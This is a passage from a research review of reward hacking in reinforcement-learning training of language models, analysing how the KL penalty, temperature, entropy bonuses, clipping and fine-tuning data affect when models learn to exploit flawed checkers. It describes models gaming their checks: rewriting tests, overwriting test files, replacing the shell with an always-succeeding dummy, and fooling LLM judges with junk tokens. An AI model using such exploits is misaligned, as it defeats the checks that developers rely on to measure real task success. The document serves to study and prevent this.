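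The researchers kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and putting the reasoning in the required format earned 1. Training followed DAPO, with GRPO's KL penalty added back. Generation and updates ran in parallel, so rollouts were one step old when the trainer used them. The trainer skipped groups in which every rollout earned the same reward.

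The first sweep covered Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The researchers trained each with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack for most of these values. A second sweep, on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model alone, went up to β = 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the exploits, from full code to subtle hints. Hacking appeared sooner at lower β, and most consistently when β was low and the prompt described the exploits in detailed English.

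In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, running three random seeds with the KL penalty and three without, and changing nothing else. The model learned to hack in both conditions, but its written reasoning described the hack less often with the penalty.

### How this compares with the theory

At β = 0.02, the KL penalty contributed about 2–3% of the total loss. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. When half of a group passes, each passing rollout has an advantage of 1, and the penalty can cancel at most 2% of that advantage.

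Even the largest KL weight in the sweep, 0.1, is far below the value of about 3 needed in theory to hold a one-in-a-thousand exploit at 10%. The hints also reduced the KL penalty for using the exploits, because the reference model receives the same prompt as the policy and a hint raises the exploit's probability under both. If a hint raises the probability under the reference model from 0.001 to 0.05, the KL divergence of a policy that always uses the exploit falls from 6.9 nats to 3.0.

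The theory explains the delay less well, since the two-option model predicts a delay of only about 1.5% at β = 0.1. The observed delay may be larger because these models reason at length before they write code. The penalty applies to all of that reasoning, which the two-option model leaves out. The difference could also be due to chance, since the first sweep appears to have used one run for each combination of model and β.

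Deng and colleagues measured how much the onset of hacking varies between runs with identical settings. They used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others, and the prediction was off by 24% on average. A difference of that size between two single runs at different β is therefore weak evidence that β had an effect. The trend across several weights and prompt styles is better evidence than any one pair of runs, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how long the penalty delays hacking.

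One run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped hacking. In several long runs, including one on a second problem set called APPS, the reward collapsed almost to zero after the model had learned to hack, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this. Anyone who stopped such a run during the collapse would have counted it as one without hacking.

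The wording of the system prompt changed how fast the model learned to hack, even when β stayed the same. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at β = 0.02 with six versions of the prompt, some asking for hacks and others forbidding them. It learned to hack with all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking, as the growth law predicts.

### When honest answers also earn the reward

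The KL penalty made a very large difference in one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with one update per batch. In one set of runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems, measured against the true answers.

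| Grader during training | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the policy had learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty prevented most of this in the larger model, though the results for that model come from single runs. In the smaller model, the penalty's benefit was within the variation across three seeds. When the rule was the grader, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight percentage points.

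One likely reason the penalty worked here but failed on the CodeContests problems is that the policy could also earn the reward by answering correctly. Among equally rewarded responses, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. If a correct answer and a page of stray brackets earn the same score, even a modest penalty therefore favours the correct answer, which the reference model is much more likely to write. On problems that the model almost never solves, it has almost no correct answers to favour, so the penalty must outweigh the whole reward to prevent the exploit.

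The penalty can do harm for the same reason. In a small hackable task in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training reduced the hack fraction, but a β of 0.3 returned it to the starting model's level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty also needs time to act. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B could solve a fifth of its problems without hacking, yet hacking took over at β = 0.001, a weight too small to matter much within 200 steps.

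All these penalties apply to the response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, penalises changes in the model's token predictions only on the prompt. On three hackable tasks, this kept hack rates below 3%, while standard training produced rates of up to 100%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

The theory of the ordinary KL penalty cannot explain that result, because a penalty on the prompt does not directly penalize the exploit. It has to work through the weights that prompt and response share. In support of this, the researchers transferred hacking from one model to another, and also reduced it, by swapping the internal activations that the prompt produces. If the finding holds on larger tasks, where developers apply a KL penalty may matter more than how strong they make it.

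### No penalty and no hacking

Removing the KL penalty does not by itself make a model hack. The AI Security Institute also tested whether its four models could learn about the exploits from documents instead of from the prompt. It fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts describing the three exploits, and then on ordinary instruction data. It then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using no KL penalty (β = 0), no hints in the prompt and two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

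The GPT-OSS models were able to use the exploits. In another set of runs, started by mistake, the document-trained models also received the hints, and all four learned to hack. Without hints, the document-trained models hacked extremely rarely before reinforcement learning began. The GPT-OSS models therefore probably failed to learn the exploits because they sampled too few rewarded ones for hacking to start growing. At that stage, there is almost no growth for a KL penalty to limit.

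GPT-OSS-120B did learn to hack without hints in a 2026 project at MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. The fellows trained it and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without a KL penalty and gave neither model documents or prompts about exploits. The training tasks came from many hackable coding environments, some built on existing benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests software repair. The fellows ordered the tasks to encourage exploration, and both models found their first exploits fairly easily.

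The models then found many more exploits. They overwrote test files, read the expected answers and computed results before a timer started. In one environment where the tests could not be overwritten, GPT-OSS-120B replaced the system's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. This worked on every problem, although the fellows had expected each one to need its own trick. Kimi K2.5 had hacked less often before training, was harder to train, and never found an exploit in one environment. When the fellows added a prompt midway that forbade hacking in the strongest terms, the hack rate dropped briefly and then recovered.

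With β at zero, GPT-OSS-120B hacked when the prompt described the exploits, did not hack after reading documents about them, and hacked unaided in a more varied set of tasks. The KL weight was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain these differences, but the number of available exploits might. If a task allows ten equally rare exploits, the first should turn up about ten times sooner than if it allowed only one. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, since Deng and colleagues found that the curriculum alone can substantially change when hacking begins.

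Offering many types of exploit does not always lead to widespread hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The gap between the reward from the exploitable checker and the reward from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests. Each problem accepted only its own type of exploit, so learning to exploit one problem may have helped little on the next. By contrast, Qwen3-8B reached a hack rate of 75% in a different coding environment, during an unprotected run in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026).

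Model families also differ in how much training on some exploits leads them to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others without asking them to hack. GPT-OSS-20B exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

### One recipe, different starting models

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, kept the reinforcement-learning recipe fixed and changed what the model was trained on beforehand. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original puzzle shows which responses are hacks.

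Eight models from the Qwen and Llama families were trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle without hacking: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. The fine-tuned models at first still almost never hacked, but most began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to hack before, peaked at hack rates of 80–90%. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero.

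A further run shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data made the difference. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same settings, hacking stayed near zero throughout, whereas training that started from the model fine-tuned on hacks had led to hacking in most responses.

Models began to hack earlier when their fine-tuning data contained more hacks. In a test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, the three small models began to hack latest at 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80% in all three cases, so for this model the share of hacks affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45–52% with the two larger shares. The growth law predicts the earlier onset, but it cannot explain a difference in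 the final hack rate.

Fine-tuning also determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, always changed the puzzle's target, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. A KL penalty with the fine-tuned model as its reference would have penalized rewriting the test only lightly, because fine-tuning had already made that exploit more likely.

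### One recipe, different checkers

The Olmo team reported that removing the KL penalty did not lead to over-optimisation. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from using the team's default recipe with a weak checker. Each task describes a set of trains and asks for a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The weak checker accepts the list because the list labels every train correctly. A stricter checker renames the trains before applying the answer, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

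The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps with each checker and scored every response with both. With the weak checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10, which corresponds to a hack rate of about 35% if every response earned either 0 or 10. No gap appeared with the stricter checker.

The Olmo team's finding is compatible with this one. Without a KL penalty, training pushed the model toward whatever the checker accepted, which was harmless when the checker accepted only real rules. The experiment does not show whether a penalty would have prevented the lists, since neither run used one.

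Other parts of the recipe could also have helped the lists spread. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by a member of the Olmo team, mentions DAPO's higher clipping bound and active sampling. Active sampling can favour rare exploits on hard problems, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does.

Longer training can also bring out an exploit that does not appear in a shorter run. Helff and colleagues tested two released 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 of these tasks. Olmo 3 never listed the trains, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning, did so in 13 tasks.

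### The recipes side by side

A dash means that the published description gives no value. "No effect" marks recipes that make one update per batch on fresh rollouts.

| Study | KL weight β | Clip bounds | Entropy bonus | Updates per batch | Help with finding exploits | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hints | 0 to 0.1 | – | – | –, rollouts one step old | described in the prompt | sooner at lower β |
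| UK AISI, documents | 0 | – | – | –, rollouts one step old | described in earlier training | Olmo models only |
| MATS fellows | 0 | – | – | – | none | both models, step not given |
| Ackermann and colleagues, judge | with and without | no effect | – | 1 | none | early without the penalty |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | none | 2 of 8 models |
| Khalifa and colleagues, fine-tuned | – | – | – | – | 1.2% of examples were hacks | most models, within 100 steps |
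| Helff and colleagues, weak checker | 0 | 0.2 / 0.272 | none | 1 | none | about step 250 |
| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0.001 | no effect | – | 1 | grading function named | steps 80 to 100 |
| EleutherAI | – | – | – | – | clues in the problem text | little hacking |

The AI Security Institute and Ackermann and colleagues varied the KL weight within their studies, but no study varied any of the other three settings. The institute also varied the hints, Khalifa and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data, and Helff and colleagues varied the checker. Clipping bounds, entropy bonuses and updates per batch differ only between studies, where the model, task and exploit also change, so readers cannot tell from the table what those three settings do. The onset steps are not comparable across rows because each study uses a different number of rollouts per step and each step changes the policy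 by a different amount.

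## Do entropy bonuses and higher temperature help exploits or hold them back?

Entropy bonuses and higher temperature can help an exploit spread or hold it back, depending on whether the policy has already found it. Both spread probability over more responses, which makes a rare exploit more likely to appear in a batch. Once the exploit is common, this keeps the policy sampling alternatives to it. Temperature can have a large effect on discovery, but the entropy bonuses in published recipes are too small to have much direct effect at either stage.

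### Temperature before discovery

In the two-option model, sampling at temperature T divides the exploit's logit by T. An exploit with p = 0.001 has a logit of −6.9. At a temperature of 1.2, the logit becomes −5.8 and the probability rises to about 0.003. This raises the chance that 256 rollouts include at least one exploit from 23% to 55%. The same temperature increases the probability of rarer exploits by a larger factor. The table shows the average number of steps until the first exploit appears, with 256 rollouts per step.

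| Probability at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 76 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.00001 | 54,000 | 390 | 58 |

These figures treat the exploit as a single choice, but the rest of the response usually has to work too, and a higher temperature makes errors more likely at every token. Suppose routine code follows the exploit, each token of that code is right with probability 0.999 at temperature 1, and any error makes the program fail. If the code is 200 tokens long, it works 82% of the time at temperature 1 and 53% at 1.2, so the higher temperature doubles the number of successful exploits instead of tripling it. If the code is longer than about 530 tokens, the higher temperature reduces the number. Higher temperature therefore favours short exploits over long honest solutions.

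Some samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 95%. If the model gives one token 99.9% and an exploit token 0.1%, top-p sampling at 95% removes the exploit token, even at a temperature of 1.2. *T1* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, combines top-p sampling with a high temperature, so its temperature alone does not show how easily a run could find an exploit.

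Temperature also affects growth. If the trainer calculates probabilities at the sampling temperature, the waiting time from the growth law becomes

$$\frac{T^2}{\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;q_0},$$

where $q_0$ is the exploit's starting probability at that temperature. For an exploit with p = 0.001, a temperature of 1.2 cuts the wait to 46% of its original length. Prime Intellect's planted words give a rough comparison. Treated as a single choice, "Tuesday" would rise from 0.16% to 0.47% at a temperature of 1.2. That is the starting rate of "ocean", which took 44 steps to reach half of all responses, compared with just over 100 for "Tuesday".

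No published experiment appears to have measured how temperature or an entropy bonus affects hacking of a flawed checker. The evidence is better that exploits take hold sooner when the policy samples them more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns at chosen rates, then calculated each pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewarded samples expected per step at the start of training.

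Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The step at which a pattern took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to its exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. All the runs used a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a pattern that makes up 0.4% of responses and always fools the judge has an exposure of about 1.0. If the pattern depends on a single choice, raising the temperature to 1.2 would increase its exposure to about 2.6, which could be enough for it to take hold within 300 steps.

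In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a policy with a higher initial hack rate could still take longer to reach onset. Sampling more rollouts per prompt, which also makes rare exploits turn up more often, could bring onset forward.

### An entropy bonus pulls toward the uniform distribution

Let u be the uniform distribution over n options. The entropy of the policy is then

$$H(\pi)=\ln n-D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,u].$$

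Since ln n is constant, an entropy bonus of weight α is the same as a KL penalty of weight α with the uniform distribution as its reference. Adding it to an ordinary KL penalty of weight β gives

$$\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]-\alpha H(\pi)=(\alpha+\beta)\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi]+\text{constant},\qquad \tilde\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The entropy bonus (weight α) and the KL penalty (weight β) together act as one stronger KL penalty toward a flatter reference, $\tilde\pi$, which is the original reference model at a temperature of 1 + α/β. With equal weights the temperature is 2, and an option with a probability of 0.1% under the original reference has about 3% under $\tilde\pi$, before any reward.

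In the two-option model with raw rewards, the entropy bonus multiplies the exploit's logit at the optimum by β/(α + β), which moves its probability toward one half. With a reference rate of 0.001 and α = β, the bonus lowers the exploit's final share from 96% to 82% when β = 0.1, but raises it from 13% to 28% when β = 0.2.

An entropy bonus has a much smaller effect during training. When the exploit's probability p is 0.001, a bonus with the published coefficient of 0.001 raises the exploit's logit only 0.2% as fast as the reward does. With η = 3, the bonus alone would need about 35,000 steps to raise p to 0.003, while a temperature of 1.2 does so immediately.

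Such a bonus is just as weak against a dominant exploit. If honest attempts always fail and advantages are normalised in groups of 16, a coefficient of 1 keeps about 3% of responses honest, and a coefficient of 0.1 keeps fewer than one in a trillion. This is partly because GRPO's normalisation gives the few remaining failures large negative advantages, while the bonus stays the same size.

Some methods use entropy without rewarding the policy for keeping it high. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an entropy term to each token's advantage but pass no gradient through it. A rewarded token is therefore reinforced more strongly if the model was uncertain when choosing it. They also found that sentences unlike those the base model usually writes tend to appear where entropy is high.

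An exploit that starts at such a point would grow faster under this method. With the method's GRPO coefficient of 0.4, the advantage of a lone success in a group of 16 rises by about 24% at a token where ten options are equally likely, but by less than 0.1% where the model gives a different option 99.9% probability.

### When entropy collapses

Entropy collapse reinforces itself. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, so the policy samples fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and narrows further. Repeated updates on the same batch can speed up the collapse.

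If the policy collapses onto honest solutions before finding an exploit, it may never find it. In the earlier example, falling entropy cut the chance of discovery from 64% to 20%. But a collapse after the exploit has taken over makes it hard to remove. Suppose developers repair the checker when 99.9% of responses use the exploit and the rest are correct. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses then contain a correct answer for training to reinforce. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 raises this to about 5%, because a higher temperature makes rare responses more likely, just as it made the exploit easier to find.

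Khalifa and colleagues found signs of such a lock-in. Their Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, whose fine-tuning data included hacks, hacked in 85.0% of responses at temperature 1 and 96.3% when it always chose the most probable token. The hacking rate of the model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone barely changed with temperature. These tests varied only the temperature used to sample the finished models, so they don't show how temperature during training affects the spread of an exploit.

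A policy should become more certain as it learns, so falling entropy is not always a problem. *Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for research agents, therefore counts a fall as a collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has levelled off. After a collapse, training resumes from the last checkpoint before it, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, until the reward reaches a new plateau. If the checker is flawed, the extra exploration could raise the reward to that plateau by finding an exploit. But if an exploit caused the collapse, returning to the earlier checkpoint could remove the exploit, at least for a time.

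Low entropy does not guarantee protection against exploits. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports faster reward hacking in policies that started with lower entropy. It attributes this to their responses being unlike the reward model's training data, which made the scores less reliable. That mechanism applies to a learned reward model, not to a test suite. The paper's argument that more conservative preference training lowers entropy is doubtful, because the formula in its proof sketch implies the opposite.

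### Why the two clipping bounds have opposite effects

Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the loss of entropy to clipping. Their explanation depends on a language model usually giving one token most of the probability. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

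When an update makes the top token more likely, its alternatives become less likely, and some fall below the lower clipping bound. Clipping then stops negative advantages from reducing their probability further, which keeps entropy higher than it would otherwise be. When an update makes the top token less likely, the alternatives become more likely, and some pass the upper bound. Clipping then stops positive advantages from increasing their probability further, which keeps entropy lower.

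Random rewards isolate this effect, because the unclipped part of the update averages to zero. For a simplified form of the update, the change in entropy is proportional to

$$P(X)\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi\mid X]-H\big)-P(Y)\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi\mid Y]-H\big),$$

where X is the set of tokens below the lower bound and Y the set above the upper bound. The quantity −ln π is larger for less likely tokens, and H is its average. For a token at 1% beside one at 99%, it is 4.6, while H is only 0.06. Clipped tokens tend to be unlikely ones, so both brackets are normally positive. The lower bound therefore adds entropy and the upper bound removes it.

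The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards and three seeds. Tightening the lower bound raised entropy, and tightening the upper bound lowered it. With both at 0.2, the upper bound had the stronger effect, so entropy fell. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models, but entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with random weights, whose token probabilities are nearly equal.

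With true rewards, removing the upper bound still raised entropy relative to ordinary clipping, and removing the lower bound reduced it. But entropy fell even without the upper bound, because learning from correct answers also makes a policy more certain. In a more controlled test, Park and colleagues copied the entire training state after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper bound lowered entropy almost three times as much as the lower bound raised it.

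They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under three clipping settings. The table averages four mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower bound | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper bound | 58.5% | 38.2% |

The gain without the upper bound was almost entirely in the first measure, which depends on occasional successes. In a separate test of 15 combinations of bounds on a smaller model, entropy likewise correlated strongly with this measure but not clearly with average accuracy.

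Finding an exploit also depends on occasional successes, so a looser upper bound may keep undiscovered exploits likely enough to be sampled, as well as letting known ones spread faster. A tighter lower bound could also preserve undiscovered exploits, by limiting how much the probability of unlikely tokens falls when they appear in failed responses. Neither bound has any effect when each batch is freshly sampled and used for only one update. Park and colleagues did not measure hacking.

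### When the majority answer is wrong

A model can also train without a checker, with each answer rewarded if it agrees with the majority of its group. If the majority is wrong, the wrong answer earns full reward and training reinforces it, much as it would an exploit. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out which settings stop the policy from collapsing onto that answer.

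In their model of a single problem, temperature changes the speed of the collapse but not its outcome. Dividing the logits by 1.2 flattens the distribution at first, but training can widen the gaps between the logits until the sampled distribution is as peaked as before. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, where they rewarded a coding model for its own certainty at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Temperature affected how fast the model collapsed, but performance eventually deteriorated at all three. With the default settings, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps.

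A term that pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution can prevent collapse if its coefficient is large enough. For ten possible answers and a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees, Hwang and Hwang prove that the policy almost always collapses if the coefficient is below 0.1 and never does if it is above 0.28. Between those values, the result depends on the starting point. A nearly uniform policy needs a coefficient of only about 0.1 to avoid collapse, while one whose leading answer already has half the probability needs 0.28, so a smaller coefficient is enough early on. An entropy bonus behaves similarly in their model, although they checked part of that result only numerically.

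They also studied a bonus of −ln(N/G) for an answer that appears N times in a group of G. Its average over the group is the entropy of the group's answers. Near collapse, G − 1 rollouts give the leading answer and one gives another. With a coefficient c, the lone answer ends up with the higher total reward when

$$c\,\ln(G-1)>1.$$

For groups of eight, this requires c to be above 0.51. If the trainer adds the bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, the required value is two to three times as large.

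Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction on 128 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Adding the bonus before the division with c = 0.6 cut this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62–77%. The bonus added before the division raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 56% to 71% but lowered average accuracy from 48% to 37%.

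The inequality also holds for an exploit if honest attempts always fail, since the exploit then has the same one-point lead in reward. But the bonus favours any rare answer, including nonsense. If honest answers also pass, the lead disappears, and even a small bonus favours whichever of the two is rarer. The bonus would then help a new exploit at first, and help honest answers once the exploit has become more common than they are. Programs would need to be grouped by method, because two programs that use the same exploit rarely match word for word.

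The comparison with majority voting does not hold for the discovery of exploits, because a majority reward goes only to answers that are already common, whereas a checker rewards an exploit the first time it appears. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. This does not protect against a rare exploit that is the only way to pass, because the checker rewards only that exploit.

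The proof does apply to an exploit and an honest answer that earn the same reward. In the single-problem model, an entropy bonus can bring their probabilities closer together, but it cannot make the less common one more likely than the other. Sampling noise, a KL penalty or training on other problems could still do so.

### Why practitioners struggle to set the bonus

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent built on Qwen3-4B. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The next two added an entropy bonus, but a small coefficient did not prevent collapse and a large one made the output incoherent. Verma found no setting that kept entropy in a healthy range, and argues that a constant bonus cannot balance a pressure toward collapse that changes during training.

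The size of the vocabulary is another possible explanation. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) notes that maximising entropy directly is delicate when a model chooses from many tokens over a long response. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability away from a nearly certain token. Spreading that 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens raises entropy three times as much as giving it all to one sensible alternative. The bonus therefore favours random tokens, and a thousand-token response would almost certainly contain several of them.

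The useful range for the coefficient can also be very narrow. If a single token among 100,000 earns a reward of 1, its probability at the optimum is 94% with a coefficient of 0.07 and 18% with 0.1. At 0.1, most of the remaining probability goes to random tokens rather than honest attempts, so a bonus strong enough to hold back an exploit could also ruin the model.

Verma's fourth version dropped the bonus and raised the upper clipping bound, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth kept the raised bound and added Clip-Cov, which ranks tokens by

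$$(p_i-\bar p)(A_i-\bar A)$$

and blocks updates on a small fraction of those with high scores. Here $\bar p$ and $\bar A$ are the averages over the batch. Entropy then settled slowly from about 0.73 toward 0.64 by step 750. This was one agent on one task, and the book's entropy plot interpolates between a few logged values, so it is weak evidence for the method in general. In other runs, Verma found that low entropy sometimes accompanied useful learning, and advises reading it alongside validation results.

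Clip-Cov would probably do little to stop a rare exploit. A rewarded token with a below-average probability and an above-average advantage has a negative score, so the method doesn't keep that token from becoming more probable. Clip-Cov could restrain the exploit only after the exploit's key token had become more probable than the average token in the batch.

Raising the temperature is simpler, and developers report benefits on ordinary tasks. *Scaling Up RL* found that a temperature of 1.2 made early training more stable, and that lower values could limit exploration too soon. *T1* reports that training at 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps, while very high temperatures also hurt performance. Neither paper measured how often the extra exploration found exploits.

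## Can any setting slow exploits without slowing honest learning?

On a particular task, a setting can slow an exploit more than it slows honest learning, but no setting can guarantee this on every task. The effects of the KL penalty, clipping bounds, entropy bonus and number of updates depend only on how probable a response is and how much reward it earned, and an exploit can match an honest solution in both. Other methods either add information about which answers are correct or assume that exploits differ from honest solutions in some particular way.

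### Pace and mix

A setting can change how soon rewarded responses of any kind become common, and it can also change what fraction of them are hacks. A slower spread of all rewarded responses gives developers more time to notice an exploit, but it delays honest learning just as much.

As shown earlier, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same mix on each prompt as the reference model, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* uses this result as its baseline and adds that the mix stays fixed throughout training if every update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

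The hack fraction over a whole data set can rise even when the mix of exploits and honest solutions on every prompt stays the same. Suppose the exploit has a probability of 1% on each of two problems, and the model solves one honestly 50% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The hack fractions are then about 2% and 91%. At first, nearly all the rewarded responses come from the easier problem, so the overall hack fraction is about 4%. Once every response to both problems passes, it is about 46%. Any setting that speeds up progress on hard problems can therefore appear to favour exploits, even if it changes only the pace of learning.

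Ordinary gradient training does change the mix on a prompt. Let $p_G$ be the probability of the honest solution, $p_H$ that of the exploit, and p their sum. For a single prompt with one response of each kind and a freely adjustable logit for each,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}=(p_H-p_G)(1-p).$$

If the honest solution is more common than the exploit, it becomes more dominant with training, and the reverse is also true. If the honest solution starts at 20% of responses and the exploit at 0.1%, the exploit's share of passing responses falls from 0.5% to about 0.03% by the time 99% of responses pass. In this idealised case, a lower learning rate only makes the policy follow the same path more slowly.

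The takeovers in Wong and colleagues' coding runs therefore look surprising, since the model initially solved a fifth of the problems and hacked in fewer than one response in a thousand. One reason they happened is that the model almost never solved some of the problems. Another is that all the problems share the model's parameters, so training on one affects its responses to the rest.

### Narrow and broad exploits

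*Wrong the Same Way* isolates the effect of shared parameters in a very small model. Each of its 64 prompts is a multiplication of two digits from 2 to 9, and an answer is any string from 00 to 99. The model is a transformer with 101,706 parameters, so the researchers could compute the probability of every answer exactly. In most runs they trained on these exact probabilities instead of samples, so discovering an exploit didn't depend on luck.

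In every run, the checker accepted the right answer to each prompt and one of the 99 wrong answers, called a leak. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same leak, from one to all 64. Supervised training had already taught the model to give the leaks occasionally. The model started with 44% accuracy and a hack fraction of about 13%.

After 400 steps without a KL penalty, the hack fraction fell to 2.5% and accuracy was 97% when each leak worked on only one prompt. When the same leak worked on every prompt, the hack fraction averaged 16% and accuracy was 84%. The hack fraction in this second case ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, and its median was slightly below the starting level.

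The advantage of a leak explains the direction of this effect. If V is the pass rate, a leak has an advantage of 1 − V on a prompt where the checker accepts it and −V on a prompt where the checker rejects it. Suppose the checker accepts it on a fraction u of prompts, and the model is equally likely to give it on all of them. If all prompts affect one another equally, the total push on the leak is proportional to

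$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

When the model's pass rate is 60%, training discourages an exploit that works on 25% of prompts and reinforces one that works on 90%. When the pass rate is 20%, training reinforces both. An exploit that works on a moderate share of prompts can therefore spread early in training, while the model mostly fails, and become less common later.

In a real model, u has to be a weighted fraction, with more weight on prompts where the model often produces the leak and on prompts whose updates strongly affect one another. Even with measured weights, this account correctly predicted the direction of other prompts' influence for only 70% of the individual prompts tested. Other effects of parameter sharing were about as large.

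A control experiment supports the claim that sharing one transformer across prompts causes the difference. The researchers gave each prompt its own copy, so that training on one prompt could not affect another. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same leak. With the leak that worked everywhere, the separate copies finished training with 96% accuracy and a lower hack fraction than at the start.

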